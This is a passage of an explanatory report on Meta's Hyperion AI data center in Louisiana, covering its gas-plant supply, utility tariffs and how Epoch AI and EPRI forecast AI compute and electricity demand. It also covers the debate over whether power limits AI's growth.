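Epoch AI has also pushed back its forecast for Hyperion. In November 2025 it expected the first phase to start in January 2028, and it now expects the end of 2028. Because delays are so common even at campuses that generate their own power, that date is better read as the earliest likely start than as the middle of the range.

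### Gas plants for other data centers

Hyperion is typical in running on gas. Turbines supply all or part of the power at Colossus 2, Abilene and Prometheus. Google's partner Crusoe applied in January 2026 for a permit to build 933 MW of gas generation at Goodnight, a campus in the Texas Panhandle, according to Cleanview. Epoch AI's *Goodnight* projects 1,006 MW of IT power there by October 2027, so the plant could not power the whole campus at full load.

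Entergy's ten plants for Hyperion would have about eight times the capacity of the Goodnight plant and almost six times that of the turbines at Colossus 2. In an August 2026 survey of the US Southeast, Singerman ranked the seven plants still awaiting approval among the largest builds that regulated utilities there had proposed for data centers. S&P Global counted 173 planned data centers in the region, which would add 9.6 GW of demand over the next five to six years, an average of about 55 MW each. Hyperion alone would account for more than half of the total if S&P Global counted it at its full planned size.

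The type of plant also affects who carries the risk. If SpaceXAI or Crusoe builds too many turbines, the company and its investors mainly bear the loss. A utility can pass such costs on to its other customers, so regulators have begun to write special terms for data centers. By late June 2026, 20 states had approved at least one tariff for very large customers and nine more were considering proposals, according to a utility trade group that Singerman cited. One of these tariffs covers Prometheus in Ohio. measuredai's *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster* explains that the utility there, AEP, charges data centers for at least 85% of the demand they sign up for. Meta's minimum bills in Louisiana serve the same purpose, but they come from its own contracts with Entergy.

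The first phase of Hyperion is about as large as the finished campuses planned at New Carlisle and in Wisconsin. At its full 5 GW, Hyperion would be more than twice the projected peak of any other campus in the table, and almost a third of the 15.7 GW of IT power at all 99 data centers that Epoch AI tracks. Microsoft instead spread its Fairwater data centers over several regions to get enough power, with the Wisconsin and Atlanta sites about 700 miles apart (SiliconANGLE, 2025). If one utility or state commission delays a Fairwater site, Microsoft can keep expanding at another. Meta has other campuses, but the 3 GW it wants to add at Hyperion depends on one utility and a single vote in Louisiana.

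## How analysts use projects like Hyperion to forecast compute and power limits

Analysts forecast AI's demand for electricity mainly by extending past trends in computing or by adding up the data centers that companies are building and planning. Hyperion appears in both kinds of forecast, and changes to its schedule are a useful test of them.

### Extending the trend in training runs

EPRI, a research institute funded mainly by electric utilities, worked with Epoch AI on a forecast of how much power the largest single training run will need. Their paper, EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), uses one formula:

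- Yearly growth in power = growth in training compute ÷ (growth in energy efficiency × growth in length of training runs)

Training compute is the total number of operations in a training run. More operations need more power, unless the chips do more work per watt or engineers spread the run over more days. Recently, compute grew by a factor of about 4 a year, efficiency by 1.4 and run length by 1.26. Dividing the growth in compute by the other two gives growth in power of 2.27 times a year, close to the 2.2 times a year that the researchers measured since 2018.

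For the years to 2030 they chose these rates:

- **Compute** keeps growing 4.2 times a year, as it has since 2018. The researchers expect this to slow eventually, "almost certainly by the 2030s", because a single training cluster would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
- **Efficiency** improves by 33% to 52% a year. The lower figure averages two estimates of past progress in chips. The higher one adds a doubling over five years from a switch to 8-bit numbers.
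- **Run length** grows by only 10% to 20% a year, down from 26% to 50%. Many runs already last about 100 days, and a run of more than 14 or 15 months would lose to one that started later with better chips and methods.

The middle values of these ranges give power growth of 4.2 ÷ (1.42 × 1.15), or about 2.6 times a year. The researchers also drew rates at random from the ranges and got a spread of 2.2 to 2.9. Starting from about 100 MW in early 2025, the largest run would need 1–2 GW by 2028 and 4–16 GW by 2030, including cooling.

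The forecast is higher than the past trend mainly because it assumes that training runs cannot get much longer, so companies would need bigger clusters to keep compute growing at the same rate. The researchers acknowledge that companies might instead accept slower growth. The paper also leaves out limits on the supply of power, and the researchers were unsure whether a 10 GW run would be possible by 2030. They supported the forecast with a list of planned data centers, which had Hyperion at 1.5 GW by the end of 2027. Epoch AI now expects no computing there until the end of 2028.

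The paper's figures for AI as a whole may have been too low. It assumed that AI data centers worldwide had 10 GW of capacity in 2025 and would pass 100 GW by 2030, but Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the total at about 30 GW by the last quarter of 2025. The paper expected growth of 60–70% a year, which cannot explain all of that gap, so its starting figure was probably too low or the two estimates count different things. Either way, a delay at one very large campus is weak evidence about AI's total power use.

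### Estimating power from cooling equipment

Epoch AI's site forecasts start from individual buildings. Since the chips' electricity ends up as heat, the cooling equipment outside a building indicates how much power the computers inside can draw. Analysts identify the type of cooling on satellite images and count the units and their fans. A statistical model based on hundreds of cooling products then estimates the capacity of each unit from its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. Epoch AI converts the result to IT power:

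- IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as power supplies and lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each. From this, the model estimated 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the capacity in a permit. When the analysts could compare the model's estimates with another figure, such as a count of chips, the estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. Larger errors are possible because the same unit can provide half to twice the predicted cooling, depending on how the operator runs it. Analysts can also misidentify equipment. Epoch AI at first calculated an impossible 1.5 GW for a building at Fairwater Wisconsin because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

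Satellite images do not show which chips a data center contains. Epoch AI infers them from what each company has been buying, so for Hyperion it has to guess what Meta will buy. Its database includes only sites where construction has started, so it covers Hyperion's first phase but not the expansion to 5 GW. Overall, it covers only an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (with a 90% range of 30% to 79%).

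### Weighting projects by how far along they are

EPRI's later forecast does include projects that are still only planned. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) forecasts that all US data centers, including those not used for AI, will use 9% to 17% of US electricity in 2030, up from 4–5% today. The forecast counts a share of the projects at each stage of development, and the last two columns of the table apply those shares to the 3 GW that Meta wants to add at Hyperion.

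| Scenario | Under construction | Advanced planning | Early planning | Share of US electricity in 2030 | Hyperion's extra 3 GW, if advanced | Hyperion's extra 3 GW, if early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Most | 25% | None | 9% | 0.75 GW | 0 |
| Medium | All | 75% | 10% | 13% | 2.25 GW | 0.3 GW |
| High | All | All | 30% | 17% | 3 GW | 0.9 GW |

The first 2 GW are under construction, so all or nearly all of that capacity would count in every scenario. The expansion fits best under advanced planning, since Meta has land, a budget and an electricity contract for it. The LPSC has not yet approved the power plants, however. EPRI published its forecast in February 2026, a month before Meta and Entergy announced that contract, so the forecast may not include the expansion.

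These weights work better for a large group of projects than for a single one. A 75% weight means that about three-quarters of such capacity will be running by 2030, but anywhere from none to most of Hyperion's own capacity could be running by then. Even if Meta goes ahead, its contracted demand will not reach its full level until September 2031. EPRI warns against treating announced capacity as a forecast of peak demand, because data centers take years to fill and usually draw less than their stated maximum.

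In *AI data center energy in 2026*, Mytton calls EPRI's estimate a useful but noisy signal of where developers want the grid to grow. He points out that an announcement is only a claim on power, land and equipment. EPRI responds to such doubts by citing Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which got broadly consistent results using projected shipments of chips and equipment. But EPRI's projections rose by about 60% in two years, mainly because companies announced and started more projects, so widespread cancellations could lower them just as quickly.

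### How the forecast for Hyperion changed

Epoch AI has revised its projection for Hyperion several times. In November 2025 it gave no date for the finished campus. On 6 November 2026 it still listed only one figure, for 2028 (Epoch AI, 2026), and three weeks later it split the project into two steps.

| Date of forecast | Projection for Hyperion |
|---|---|
| August 2025 (with EPRI) | 1.5 GW by the end of 2027 |
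| November 2025 | First phase in January 2028; about 5 million H100e when complete |
| Mid-2026 | 3.7 million H100e in January 2028 |
| 6 November 2026 | 1,632 MW in 2028 |
| 27 November 2026 | 2.84 million H100e (1,117 MW) at the end of 2028; 5.24 million (2,064 MW) at the end of 2029 |

The later start and the size of the first step both seem to come from the gas plants. In 2025 Epoch AI relied on construction progress and permit applications, but it now uses the dates when Entergy Louisiana expects to open the plants. Entergy had planned on 2028 and 2029 from the beginning. The first two plants will have a capacity of 1,508 MW, and dividing that by 1.35 gives 1,117 MW, the size of the first step. Epoch AI has apparently assumed that the site will need 1.35 MW of generating capacity for each megawatt of computing, and that only these two plants will supply it at first.

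The projected total has meanwhile grown from 3.7 million to 5.24 million H100e. Projected IT power rose by 26% between the two November forecasts, probably because the September satellite image showed more buildings and cooling equipment. If the mid-2026 projection also assumed 1,632 MW, the rest of the increase comes from Epoch AI raising its estimate of computing per megawatt by about 12%, which would make sense for chips that Meta installs a year later.

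The new total may be somewhat high. It would mean that the site needs about 2.5 GW with cooling, more than the first three plants can produce and more than the 2.2 GW that Meta told the LPSC it might need. The difference is well within Epoch AI's margin of error.

Epoch AI's estimate of Hyperion's size has therefore returned to about 5 million H100e after a drop to 3.7 million in mid-2026, while the estimated start date has moved back by almost a year. Revisions for other sites had different causes. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* reports that analysts cut their estimate for QTS Cedar Rapids from 3.67 million to 2.25 million H100e in October 2026 because they now expect older chips in part of the site. Epoch AI's *Changelog* explains that they moved back their timeline for Abilene in April after an Oracle post implied that only 200 MW was running. Satellite images are good evidence of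 how much cooling a company has installed, but much weaker evidence of when the power will arrive or which chips the site will use.

### Hyperion and the seven-month trend

The computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, as Epoch AI found by fitting a line to ten successive records. Colossus 1 had 100,000 H100e in September 2024. The end of 2028 is 52 months later, or about 7.4 doublings, so the trend gives:

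- 100,000 × 2^7.4 ≈ 17 million H100e

Hyperion's projected 2.84 million H100e is a sixth of that. The trend is uncertain because it rests on few records. When Epoch AI randomly varied the data to allow for errors, growth ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year, with a central estimate of 3.3. Even at 2.3 times a year, the record would reach about 3.7 million H100e by the end of 2028, more than Hyperion's projected total.

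In mid-2026 Epoch AI expected the computing capacity of the largest single data center to fall behind its trend, then catch up in late 2027 or early 2028, when QTS Cedar Rapids and Hyperion were due. It has since cut its projection for QTS Cedar Rapids and pushed back Hyperion's expected date. It now expects Fairwater Wisconsin to be the largest site in 2028, with 4.53 million H100 equivalents in the middle of the year, a little under half of what the trend would give. On current projections, growth in the capacity of the largest site is slowing.

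Better chips alone will not close the gap, because the trend in computing already includes them. The record for computing at a single site has doubled every seven months, and the record for power every ten. The difference implies that computing per watt improves by about 43% a year, close to the 40% Epoch AI measures for AI hardware. With the chips Epoch AI assumes for Hyperion, 17 million H100e would need 6.7 GW of IT power, more than Meta plans for the whole expanded campus.

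Companies could still train larger models by spreading each run over several sites. The computers must exchange updates to the model throughout training, which requires a lot of fiber-optic cable and becomes less efficient over long distances. Google nevertheless trained its Gemini models in data centers in more than one metropolitan area, according to EPRI. In October 2025 Epoch AI outlined a 10 GW run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, though it thought companies would probably build sites of several gigawatts first.

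Besides training one large model, a campus's chips can answer users' questions, run experiments or train smaller models, and they stay in use after a training run of a few months ends. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that AI's power use was split roughly equally between training, experiments and running finished models. A 2022 paper from Facebook put training at only 20% and running models at 70%, but those figures may predate the company's work on very large language models. Hyperion's 5 GW is therefore an upper limit on what a training run there could use, and Meta may never devote the whole campus to one. A run at the bottom of the 4–16 GW forecast for 2030 would need most of the power that Hyperion could have by then, or several smaller campuses working together.

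### Whether power limits AI's growth

The think tank CSIS makes a strong case in *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* (2025) that electricity is the tightest constraint on US computing, ahead of chips. The rated capacity of US power plants grew by 172 GW after 2010, but much of the growth was in wind and solar, which grid operators cannot count on at times of peak demand. CSIS found that the capacity likely to be available at those times did not grow and may have shrunk. Almost every new gigawatt of data centers therefore needs a new gigawatt of dependable supply. Gas turbine manufacturers had such long waiting lists that a plant ordered in 2025 was unlikely to open before 2030.

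A Works in Progress article argues instead that the United States has enough electricity, but that grid operators take too long to connect new plants and large customers. The median power plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. Developers withdrew 72% of the connection requests they had made since 2000, and each withdrawal can force engineers to repeat their studies for other projects in the queue. The article proposes auctioning faster places in the queue and letting plants connect before grid upgrades are finished if the plants agree to shut down at peak times.

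The two explanations can both be true, since the grid can have spare power for most of the year and still run short on the hottest days. An AI campus runs almost constantly, so it adds to demand on those days. CSIS's explanation fits Hyperion better, because faster paperwork alone would not have produced 2 GW of spare capacity in northeast Louisiana, and Entergy has to build both power plants and transmission lines.

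Whether enough power plants get built depends partly on how their owners are paid. *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026) models a competitive market based on Texas, in which each new plant lowers the price its owner receives for electricity from existing plants. Investors may therefore stop building while demand is still rising. Entergy Louisiana has less reason to limit construction, because regulated rates and Meta's contracts guarantee much of its income.

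#### What a delay costs

Companies can also pay more to get power sooner. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) compared the costs of a grid connection, off-grid gas plants, and off-grid solar panels with batteries, adding to each the value of the computing lost during construction. They priced an hour on one H100 chip at $2.40, the market rent. On energy costs alone, the grid was usually cheapest. With lost computing included, one type of solar and battery system, which they assumed would take two years to build, was cheapest in 85% of US locations. If gas plants took three years instead of about four, that share fell to 55%, and gas was cheapest in 35%.

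The exact shares depend heavily on these assumed building times, and the researchers used waiting times for power plants as a stand-in for those of data centers. Their method also assumes that a company's chips sit idle until the power arrives. At $2.40 an hour, leaving Hyperion's first 2.84 million H100e idle for a year would cost about $60 billion. But Meta has not committed to those chips and can install them elsewhere, so it would mainly lose the use of the buildings. The first phase should cost about $25 billion to build, and at the study's 7% discount rate, delaying all of it by a year would cost roughly $1.7 billion.

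Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. Hyperion's costs partly support this view. All ten gas plants should cost $16.1 billion, about 8% of the $190 billion that the full campus would cost with chips. A company spending that much on computing can afford to pay far more than usual for electricity to get it sooner. But paying more does not always bring power sooner, especially when turbine makers are sold out for years. Works in Progress noted that Zuckerberg has said Meta would build bigger clusters if it could get the energy.

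The finished buildings at Hyperion are good evidence that electricity, rather than construction, is now holding back the site. The shortage need not have surprised Meta, since Entergy's dates were public before contractors cleared the land. Nor do the idle buildings show that Meta has less computing overall than it would otherwise have. In October and November 2026, Epoch AI recorded growth at two other Meta data centers, of 34,000 H100e in Los Lunas, New Mexico, and 69,000 in Aiken, South Carolina. To measure how much power limits Meta as a whole, analysts would need to know how many chips it has left unused or decided not to buy for lack of power.
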